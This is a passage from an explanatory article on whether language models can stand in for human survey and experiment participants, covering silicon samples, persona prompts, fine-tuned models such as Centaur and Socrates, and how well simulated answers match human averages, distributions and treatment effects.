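# Language models as substitutes for human research participants

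## What a stand-in for a human participant has to do

Psychologists, political scientists, economists and market researchers learn about people by asking them questions and recording their choices. In recent years some have put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and analysed the output as if people had produced it. A participant simulator is a language model used to produce the responses a person would give in a study. A silicon sample is a set of simulated survey respondents. Argyle, Busby and colleagues coined that term in *Out of One, Many* (2022) for the simulated American voters they built with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

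The practice has spread beyond universities. Companies sell AI participants for market research, as *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) notes, and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses how political campaigns can now test messages on focus groups of synthetic voters. But *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

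Much of the interest in simulated participants comes from the cost of surveying people. Fewer people now respond to surveys, so pollsters must contact more of them, and one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for the first of their three studies. Simulated answers also arrive almost at once, and a model can answer a questionnaire of any length without tiring. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) lists another attraction, which is that simulation could help with behavioural science's long-standing problem of samples too small to detect the effects it looks for.

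Some proposed uses of simulated participants go beyond saving money. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists studies of elites and small minorities who are hard to recruit, studies of people in the past, and experiments too harmful to run on anyone, such as the 1971 Stanford Prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. Human answers are hard to collect in all these cases, which makes simulation appealing but also makes its accuracy hard to check.

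### From text prediction to a survey answer

Given some text, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). This is called next-token prediction. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while the reverse is true for "Can you eat". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. Running the same question many times can therefore produce different answers.

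A setting called temperature (T) controls how randomly the software picks the next token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.7, the value Argyle and colleagues used, they become roughly 69, 26 and 5 per cent. At 0, the software picks the most likely token every time. A low temperature therefore makes simulated respondents agree with one another more, regardless of what the model has learned about people.

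What the model has learned depends on its training, which comes in stages. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, such as a recipe, a forum argument or a half-completed questionnaire. Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The chatbots most people know have gone through this stage. Lyman (2025) calls post-training alignment and points out that social scientists often overlook it. It matters because post-training favours answers that raters like, while a stand-in for survey respondents must also give ill-informed, rude and unpopular answers, in the proportions in which people give them. Fine-tuning is further training on a dataset chosen for a particular purpose, which in this field usually means records of human behaviour.

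### Turning a model into a participant

Researchers have four main ways to make a language model stand in for a participant. Three change only the text the model receives. The table shows one survey question put in each of these three ways. The wording is illustrative, but the topic and style of answer resemble an item that *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) took from Pew's polls.

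| Method | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain question | How much does easy legal access to guns contribute to gun violence? A. A great deal. B. A fair amount. C. Not too much. D. Not at all. Answer: |
| Persona prompt | I am a 67-year-old woman. I live in Ohio. Politically, I am a strong Republican. *(Then the same question and options.)* |
| One person's record | Asked how often I attend church, I answered "every week". Asked whether I own a gun, I answered "no". Asked how far I trust the police, I answered "a fair amount". *(Then perhaps hundreds more of this person's real answers, and the same question and options.)* |

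When asked a plain question, a model gives its default answers, which don't represent any particular person. A persona prompt tells the model what kind of person to answer as. Researchers can also create a digital twin, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes as using rich information about an individual to mimic that person's behaviour. This information may include earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Researchers train it on people's responses in past studies so that it gives those responses a higher probability. The best-known example is Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

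Researchers also have to choose how to get an answer from the model's output. Santurkar and colleagues used the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters instead of sampling answers. They ignored every other token and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. If A to D receive 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, the simulated population splits 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent. Other researchers restrict the output to the valid options and record one choice per respondent, or let the model write freely and then classify what it wrote.

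The procedure used to get an answer from the model changes the results. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight such procedures on political surveys from the United States and Germany, using ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and 32 million simulated answers. To test robustness, they reversed the answer options or replaced their full text with letters, neither of which should matter much. For the larger models, agreement between the versions (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.27 when the researchers used first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they restricted the output to valid options. The best procedure also depended on the goal. Restricting the model to a single valid choice was best overall at predicting individuals' answers, while asking it to state a percentage for every option most closely matched the distribution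 of answers within groups.

A simulated participant's answers also depend partly on how the researcher words the persona. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) sampled 47 earlier papers and found three main ways of addressing the model: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", or a short interview in which the respondent states her gender and ethnicity. Some papers signalled the group only through a name, such as "Ms. Hernandez". Lutz and colleagues tested the combinations on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Interviews and names produced less stereotyped descriptions, and opinions closer to those of the real group.

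### Why text might carry people's answers

The argument for substitution starts with the training text, in which people write about what they believe, whom they voted for, and what they bought and why. Much of this writing also contains signs of who the writer is. To predict it well, a model has to use the connection between who people are and what they write. For example, after several paragraphs by a churchgoing rancher, some political sentences are more likely than others. If so, a description of a person at the start of a questionnaire should shift the model's probabilities towards the answers such a person would give.

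Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, some for and some against the same groups, whereas most discussion had treated a language model's bias as a single, uniform fault. They also argued that the right description in the prompt could select the bias that matched a given part of the population. They called the degree of match algorithmic fidelity.

The argument is reasonable and explains why the method works as well as it sometimes does, but it has limits that are clear before any experiment. What people choose to write may differ from what they would tell an interviewer, and people who write little are poorly represented in the text. Post-training may then disrupt whatever connection the base model had learned. The argument also concerns groups, not individuals. Argyle and colleagues did not expect each silicon respondent to match its human counterpart, only that the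 distributions would agree in a large enough sample. They also suggested that the human-like output stems from "human-like underlying concept associations". A match between two sets of answers cannot establish this, because it is a claim about what happens inside the model.

### Four targets

Much of the disagreement about participant simulators comes from people who have different jobs in mind for them. Researchers want four things from participants:

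1. the average answer to a question, or the difference between the averages of two experimental groups;
2. the spread of answers, meaning how many people give each one;
3. the answer of a particular person;
4. evidence about the mental process that produced the answer.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) defines exactly what it means for a simulator to get the average, the spread and individual answers right. It writes each person's answer as the average human answer to that question plus that person's deviation from it. A simulator gets the average right if its average answer to the question matches the human average. It gets the spread right if its answers vary around their average as widely as people's answers do, and with the same distribution shape. It gets individuals right only if each simulated deviation matches that of the real person it stands for.

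A simulator can pass one test and fail the next. In a small example, six people rate a policy from 1 to 5, and two answer 1, two answer 3 and two answer 5. A simulator that always answers 3 gets the average exactly right but shows no disagreement. Another simulator produces two 1s, two 3s and two 5s, but assigns the 5s to the policy's opponents and the 1s to its supporters. It gets both the average and the spread exactly right but is wrong about everyone with a strong opinion. Ahn and colleagues make the same point by shuffling the predictions for a question among the respondents, which changes nothing except that each prediction now belongs to the wrong person.

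Real models show this pattern. Ahn and colleagues re-analysed predictions that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had made for 1,728 people on 133 questions from a set of new studies, using each person's earlier survey records. Across questions, the model's averages correlated at 0.77 with the human averages. For the typical question, its answers spread only 63 per cent as widely as the human ones. Its predictions accounted for 4.4 per cent of the variation of individuals around the average. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on people's earlier answers raised the spread to 93 per cent of the human figure, but the correlation between averages fell to 0.59, and the model captured less than half as much of how particular people differ from the average on particular questions. This is only one model and one way of fine-tuning it, but it shows that a gain on one target can come with a loss on another.

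Most published tests cover only the easiest target. Among 52 empirical papers that applied simulated answers, Ahn and colleagues counted 35 that checked only averages, 11 that checked distributions, and 6 that compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. An average is enough for some studies; a company choosing between two slogans, for example, may not need to know who prefers which.

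Many analyses depend on how people's answers to different questions are related. A political scientist may ask whether people who distrust the courts also oppose immigration, and a simulator can reproduce the totals for both questions while getting the link between them wrong. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) warns that good aggregate fit does not guarantee that such relationships are accurate. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) scores the correlations between measures separately from the distribution of each one. It also scores the type of error on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong, because a simulator can miss as many puzzles as people do without giving the same wrong answers.

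Even perfect prediction of individuals' choices would not provide evidence about the mental process behind them. Suppose a person takes a certain $50 over an even chance of $110. Perhaps she weighed the amounts against the odds and disliked the risk. Perhaps she follows a simpler rule and avoids any option that might pay nothing. Both accounts predict the same choice here, but they predict different choices on other problems, such as $50 against a 99 per cent chance of $500. A language model might reach the right prediction in a third way, from how textbooks word such problems. Psychologists write cognitive models, which are small mathematical models of how people perform one kind of task, to tell such accounts apart. A cognitive model can be informative about the process even if it predicts individual choices rather badly.

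Even a baffling response from a human participant is evidence about human minds, because a human mind produced it. A simulator's response becomes evidence of that sort only after researchers have shown that the model and the mind work alike in the relevant respect. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), the evidence required depends on the claim. Simulating survey responses mainly requires a demonstrated match with human data, while claiming that the model and the mind share a mechanism also requires causal evidence. To get it, researchers alter components inside the model and check that its behaviour changes as the theory predicts, much as neuroscientists learn from brain lesions.

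Critics raise three main objections to participant simulators. The first is that training text over-represents some people and their views, which biases the simulated answers. The second is that simulated people vary too little. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic respondents tend to make some answers look nearly universal. The third is that a model may predict human choices and still work nothing like a human mind. To support this objection, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small wording changes that greatly changed a question's meaning, and found that the models' answers, including Centaur's, then diverged from people's.

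## How well models predict average answers and experimental effects

Most of the encouraging evidence about participant simulators concerns averages. Some studies compare a model's average answer to a question with the human average. The rest test whether a model can predict how much an experiment will shift the human average, which is harder and matters more to anyone hoping to skip or shorten an experiment.

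### The first comparisons

Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell a model's answers from human ones. They should also be able to infer from an answer what kind of person the prompt described. The answer should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. Finally, the relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for these criteria, but wanted repeated support across datasets, measures and groups.

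In their first study, GPT-3 listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans, as real Americans had done in an earlier survey. They then hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges took GPT-3's lists to be human about as often as the human ones (61.2 per cent against 61.7 per cent). They correctly guessed the political side of the writer, real or simulated, less often for GPT-3's lists (52.8 per cent) than for the human lists (60.1 per cent), where random guessing would score 33 per cent.

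In the second study, Argyle and colleagues described each respondent in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, in a short first-person backstory. They then recorded the probability GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name as the next words after "I voted for". The average probability of a Republican vote was 39.1 per cent for 2012, against 40.4 per cent in the survey. For 2016 the figures were 43.2 and 47.7 per cent, and for 2020 they were 47.2 and 41.2 per cent. The error was largest for 2020, and GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included that year's result. The six-point error was large enough to cut the Democratic lead among these respondents from almost 18 points in the survey to under 6 in GPT-3's estimate.

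GPT-3's prediction matched each respondent's reported vote in 85 to 89 per cent of cases. The backstories included the respondent's party and ideology, which made many votes easy to predict. Agreement was 97 per cent for strong partisans but only 53 to 62 per cent for independents, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) brought the idea to economics in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They argued that a language model is an implicit model of a human being, which they called *Homo silicus*. Economists could give it money, information and preferences and see what it chose, as they do on paper with the perfectly rational *Homo economicus*. They re-ran several published experiments, including a 1986 study of fairness by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues and a 1988 study of people's preference for the status quo. In a February 2026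 revision, they describe the results as "qualitatively similar" to the originals, which refers to direction and pattern, not size. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) also tried to replicate well-established experiments with simulated samples in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*.

The closest match in this early work came from moral psychology. For *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from earlier research, which ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings. To help the model, the researchers first showed it examples from a separate set of 16 scenarios, according to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023). Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, told Axios he wondered whether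 psychologists still need to ask humans when GPT gives the same answers.

In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), Jacqueline Harding, Long and Laskowski replied that human subjects remain indispensable. Agreement on known cases does not justify replacing them. Dillion and colleagues could compute a correlation only because psychologists already had human ratings for all 464 scenarios. A new study is worth running because nobody has the human answers yet, and the only way to check whether the agreement extends to it is to collect some of those answers.

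The correlation of 0.95 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when scenarios run from rudeness to violence, a model that gets only the rough order of severity right will score very well. In a later study, Matthew Grizzard's team collected ratings of 60 situations from 940 people and compared the averages with predictions from GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human ones in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

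### Predicting what an experiment will find

In a typical experiment, researchers show a message to one group and not to another. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the treatment effect. If 48 per cent of those who read the message support a carbon tax and 44 per cent of the others do, the effect is 4 percentage points. A model can predict both averages closely and still get the effect wrong. If it predicts 46 per cent for both groups, it is only 2 points off each average, but its predicted effect is zero.

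Early models were poor at reproducing experimental results. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran GPT-3.5 through 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated published psychology experiments with new participants. Of the eight studies they could analyse, the model reproduced the original result in three. GPT-4 did much better in a larger replication by Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), summarised in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. It reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of main effects and 46 to 63 per cent of interactions, where the size of an effect depends on some other factor.

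In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to forecast the results of a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions, instead of playing the participants. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89 and GPT-3.5's at 0.07, while the combined forecasts of 119 human experts correlated at 0.87. A negative finding about an older model is therefore weak evidence about its successors.

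The largest test of how well simulated participants predict experimental effects is by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. They built an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had registered every experiment in advance, so the archive should contain fewer flukes than the published literature. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a respondent, the text that respondent would have seen and the survey question. They simulated a representative sample for each condition and estimated the treatment effect by subtracting one condition's average answer from the other's, as they would with human data.

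The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled guesses of human forecasters. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 working paper on a slightly different version of the archive. The 2026 version also covers 15 megastudies, experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower across their 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study that averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This suggests that the model and the forecasters make partly different mistakes.

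### Why a high correlation can hide the wrong size

The same study found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. According to Bickley, the predictions were around twice the real size. A correlation of 0.85 is compatible with this because correlation does not depend on scale.

Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation depends on how far each number is from the average of its set. These distances are −2, 0 and 2 for the true effects and −4, 0 and 4 for the predictions. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 8 + 0 + 8 = 16. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(8 × 32) = 16, gives a correlation of exactly 1, even though every prediction is double the true effect. Predictions of 12, 14 and 16 would also have a correlation of 1, although each is 10 points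 too high.

The perfectly correlated model in the example makes errors of 2, 4 and 6 points. Predicting zero effect for every message would produce errors of the same size, so by this measure the model does no better.

Errors in the predicted size of an effect matter more for some uses than others. A campaign choosing the best of three messages only needs the predictions to rank them correctly. Hullman and colleagues describe proposals to use simulation only for relative information of this kind. A health department deciding whether a message is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect. A researcher planning an experiment does too, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Someone who plans for an effect of 8 points when the true effect is 4 will recruit a quarter of the people required, and may well conclude that a working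 message failed.

Dividing every predicted effect by the same number would not correct models' overestimates, because the size of the error varies. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in earlier studies, models overestimated effects by a factor of 2 to 10 and got the direction wrong for 10 to 32 per cent of significant effects. Any correction therefore needs some human data from the setting being studied.

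The distortion also varies between models on a single experiment, as *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* showed in April 2026. In the human experiment, 522 Americans rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 244 saw each headline with an AI-generated label such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate", and 278 saw no labels. The researchers wrote a prompt for each human rating, containing the headline, any label, and the person's political affiliation and other available details. They gave these prompts to three models and ran the same statistical analysis on the simulated ratings as on the human ones. This tests whether a researcher would reach the same conclusions from both sets of ratings, which is a stricter test than comparing averages.

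| Source of ratings | Gap between headlines favouring one's own side and the other side | Share of variation linked to seeing labels (partial η²) | Correlation with human rating shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.003 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.002 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.168 | 0.72 |

The last column compares how much the labels moved ratings in each of 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. The labels affected all three models' ratings, and the effects tended to be larger in the same combinations as for people. Gemma does about as well as GPT-5.2 on this measure and Llama a little worse, but the column doesn't show how badly Gemma and Llama missed the size of some effects. Gemma reproduced barely a third of the partisan gap. Llama reproduced none of it, and its partial η² for the labels was more than fifty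 times the human figure. Some of that excess may be an artefact, because partial η² compares an effect with the leftover variation in the answers, and the researchers ran every model at temperature 0, which removes one source of that variation. GPT-5.2, by far the most capable of the three, was close to the human result throughout. This gives some reason to expect more capable models to reproduce effect sizes more accurately, though the experiment covers only one task and one prompt.

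Researchers who have no experimental results to compare with often check whether the simulated answers look realistic. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether that check is useful. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulate every participant in a climate experiment that tested 11 interventions on 59,508 people in 62 countries, and compared the models with simple regressions fitted to the human data. The models predicted individual people's answers nearly as well as the regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But on treatment effects the models were off by about 9 points, and the regressions by a little over 4.

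Li and Ji then selected a prompt as a researcher in the field would have to, using only answers from the control group. The prompt that brought simulated answers closest to real ones included examples from similar respondents. In eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, this prompt made the estimated effects less accurate. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of pro-environmental action, the error rate rose from 8 points to 44. This makes sense because nobody in a control group has received the treatment, so their answers cannot show how people react to it.

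Effects on behaviour were harder to predict than effects on attitudes. Belief in climate change and pro-environmental action correlated at only 0.11 among the human participants, but at between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulated data, depending on the prompt. Because the simulated people acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do, an intervention that changed their beliefs could easily appear to change their behaviour too. All three models are small and cheap, and stronger ones may do better, but the warning about control groups applies whichever model is used.

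### Training on past experiments

One way to improve models' predictions of experiments is to train them on data from past experiments. Kolluri and colleagues assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 American social science experiments. They fine-tuned two open models on it, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and called the resulting models Socrates. Each training example paired a person's demographics, the experimental condition and the question with the person's answer. They trained the models on 170 studies and tested them on the other 40.

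The main score was the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the simulated distribution into the human one. Here it runs from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning reduced Qwen's distance from 0.205 to 0.151, or from about 1.2 points to 0.9 on a seven-point scale. Before fine-tuning, Qwen did no better than spreading the answers evenly over the scale, which scores 0.203. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, scored 0.174. Resampling the human data gave 0.125, which is roughly the best any model could do.

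Gains were larger when the model was trained on part of the same study. Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama on three quarters of the conditions in each study and tested it on the rest. The distance fell from 0.219 to 0.063, which is better than the resampling limit of 0.090 for those data. This would be useful to a researcher who has tested some messages and wants to try others on the same question. But most treatments move answers only a little, so a model that had learned how people usually answer a question and made no use of the new message might also score well.

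The scores don't show whether Socrates predicts treatment effects. Kolluri and colleagues measured how closely the distribution of the model's answers matched the human one within each condition, not how well the model predicted the difference between conditions. If fine-tuning shifts the model's answers in both conditions towards the human ones by the same amount, the distributions match more closely but the predicted effect is as wrong as before. When the researchers trained Qwen with the method that produced the best-matching distributions, its accuracy on individual answers fell from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent.

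### Has the model already read the result?

A model may predict a published experiment correctly because the paper, or a news story about it, was in its training text. This problem, called contamination, is a risk in every test on well-known studies, including the classic economics experiments used by Horton and colleagues. It could also affect the results of *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), which reported 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments from the leading economics literature. A model that recalls published results will score well on these tests but may fail on new experiments, which are the ones researchers need it to predict.

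Dillion and colleagues tried to rule out contamination by giving GPT-3.5 the start of a moral scenario and checking whether it completed the text word for word. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, it did not, and they argued that the model had not seen the data. This check detects memorised wording, but a model can learn a study's finding without being able to reproduce its materials.

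A better approach is to test the model on results that were not public when its training data ended. Ashokkumar and colleagues could do this because many studies in their archive were still unpublished at GPT-4's cutoff. Correlations remained high for studies neither published nor posted online by then. In *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), Luke Hewitt says the model made "fairly accurate predictions even for entirely novel experiments", where many people would have expected it to fail. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply reproducing results from its training data, though it still overestimated effect sizes.

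The test becomes harder to repeat with each new model, because the training text includes more recent studies and many models can now search the web while they answer. Hewitt told Miller that researchers may need an archive of studies that have never been online.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used another method to avoid testing models on results from their training data. The study included only papers whose results first became public in 2026. Economists often register a detailed plan before they run an experiment. Vivalt gave these plans to six models, without web access, and asked them to forecast each effect. Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, whose training data ended in April 2026, that left 862 effects from 21 papers.

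Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The older GPT-5.1 scored 0.030 on the same questions. Some of the remaining error comes from the reported effects, which are estimates from limited samples. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's squared error fell by nearly two fifths. The forecasts were only somewhat exaggerated. The line relating results to forecasts had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal and a model that doubled every effect would get 0.5.

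Vivalt took several precautions against leaks. Vivalt asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the papers Vivalt kept but some in papers excluded because their findings had come out earlier, which suggests that this check works at least some of the time. Vivalt also removed the best-predicted papers one after another, reasoning that leaked results would be among them. Even with about half the papers removed, the models still beat the average of the other papers.

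This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can predict the size of an effect it has not read about, but the models were forecasting results, not simulating participants. A forecaster can use the knowledge that most treatments do little, while a simulated participant only reacts to the message it is shown, which may be one reason simulated effects come out too large. Vivalt's sample also favours studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer.

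## How Centaur was trained and what it predicted

Kolluri and colleagues trained their models on survey experiments, in which each person gave about seven answers on average. In many laboratory experiments in psychology, a participant may instead make hundreds of choices in one session and learn from the result of each, and the researcher wants to know how one choice leads to the next. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned to predict such choices one at a time. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature in July 2025.

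### Ten million choices written out as text

The training dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The participants played slot machines, memorised strings of letters, sorted shapes into categories, and guessed the weather from tarot cards. Binz and colleagues chose only experiments that had public records of every trial and that they could put into words without losing much information. They transcribed each experiment by hand and kept close to the original instructions. Each document contains one person's entire session, up to about 32,768 tokens.

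In one experiment, people chose between pairs of lotteries. In an abbreviated trial, lottery N offers 4 points with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, while lottery U offers 3 points for certain. The trial ends "You press U", with double angle brackets around the U to mark it as the human response. Lottery N is worth 3.2 points on average, so this person gave up an average of 0.2 points for certainty.

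A few experiments supply much of the data. According to the preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), 2.6 million choices come from a task in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Almost 1.5 million more come from a game in which people pumped up a balloon for points and lost them if it burst. Together the two make up nearly two fifths of Psych-101. The overall scores are averages over choices, so large experiments affect them more.

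### Training on the human responses alone

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Adjusting all of them would take a great deal of computing power, so they used a cheaper method known as low-rank adaptation. Each layer of the model multiplies its input, X, by a large grid of numbers, W. The method leaves W as it is and adds a second term to the layer's output, Y:

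Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Training changes only L₁ and L₂, which are long, narrow grids, while α scales their effect. If W had 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it would contain 100 million numbers. Centaur's adapters have a rank of 8, so L₁ would have 10,000 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ would have 8 rows and 10,000 columns, for a total of 160,000 numbers. Across the whole model, the added parameters came to 0.15 per cent of the original ones. Training took about five days on a single high-end graphics processor. The researchers made only one training pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and gets worse on new data.

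Ordinary language-model training penalises the model for every token it fails to predict. Binz and colleagues counted only the tokens inside the angle brackets, which in the lottery trial meant only the "U". Without this restriction, most of the training would have gone into predicting the experimenters' instructions and payoffs instead of the participants' choices.

Centaur's improvement over Llama seems to come from the behavioural data rather than from further training of any kind. The researchers tested three other versions of Llama, which their developers had tuned to follow instructions, to reason, or for a mixture of purposes that included role-play. None of them predicted human choices better than the original Llama did.

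### How the predictions are scored

Before each choice, the model assigns a probability to every available option. The negative log-likelihood of the choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, 0.5 scores 0.69, and 0.1 scores 2.30, so confident wrong predictions raise the score sharply. The researchers average these scores over all choices, and a lower average is better.

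Raising e to the power of minus the average score converts the score back into a typical probability. For Centaur's average of 0.44, this is e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64. The typical probability is a geometric mean, which low probabilities pull down more than they would an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. The table shows the main results, with typical probabilities in brackets.

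| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 (0.64) | 0.58 (0.56) | 0.56 (0.57) |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.63 (0.53) | 0.61 (0.54) |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 (0.66) | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.98 (0.38) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (0.19) | 1.92 (0.15) | – |

Scores in different rows are hard to compare, because guessing is easier when there are fewer options. Random guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three.

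### New people, familiar experiments

For the first test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 per cent, who had made 992,867 choices. Fine-tuning improved the predictions in every experiment. Centaur also predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had built such a model. Each of the 14 cognitive models was designed for a particular kind of task, and one was a version of prospect theory, an influential account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities.

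The exception was a grammar test. The model that won there was a lookup table of how often people gave each answer to each question, so it was hardly a theory of the mind. In the preprint's full list of scores, the cognitive model was also ahead on a slot-machine task called the horizon task (0.36 against 0.40, where lower is better), though the Nature paper counts only one exception.

Centaur's gains are consistent but modest. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was 0.20 between Centaur and Llama and 0.18 between Centaur and the cognitive models, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Llama without any fine-tuning was almost level with the cognitive models overall, partly because some of those models predicted poorly. On a large set of choices between gambles, for example, the preprint gives the prospect theory model a score of 0.66, barely better than the 0.69 for random guessing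 (lower is better). Llama scored 0.53 and Centaur 0.43.

The cognitive models did so poorly partly because the researchers estimated a single set of parameter values for all the training participants. The prospect theory model, for example, made the same prediction for a cautious gambler as for a bold one. Centaur had each participant's whole session so far in its prompt, so it could adjust its predictions to that person.

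An additional analysis suggests that seeing a participant's earlier choices greatly improved Centaur's predictions. Binz and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling, the best prediction possible given that people are partly inconsistent, for the set of gambles and for an experiment that offered people a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. Centaur scored substantially better than the estimated ceiling in both, because the usual way of estimating it treats each choice as independent, while Centaur could use patterns across a session. When the researchers removed the earlier choices from the prompt, Centaur only matched the cognitive models, at roughly half the estimated ceiling.

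On these two tasks, Centaur's advantage came from using what the person had already done. This is useful when a simulator has a real person's record to work from, but it doesn't show that Centaur has a better account than prospect theory of how people value a gamble they have never seen.

### Letting the model make its own choices

In all the tests so far, Centaur predicted a person's next choice after seeing that person's real earlier choices. A model that replaces a participant has no such record. In an open-loop simulation, the model makes a choice, the task returns a result, and both go into the prompt for the next choice. An unusual early choice or result can then affect everything that follows. Binz and colleagues call this a much stronger test and ran it on three tasks.

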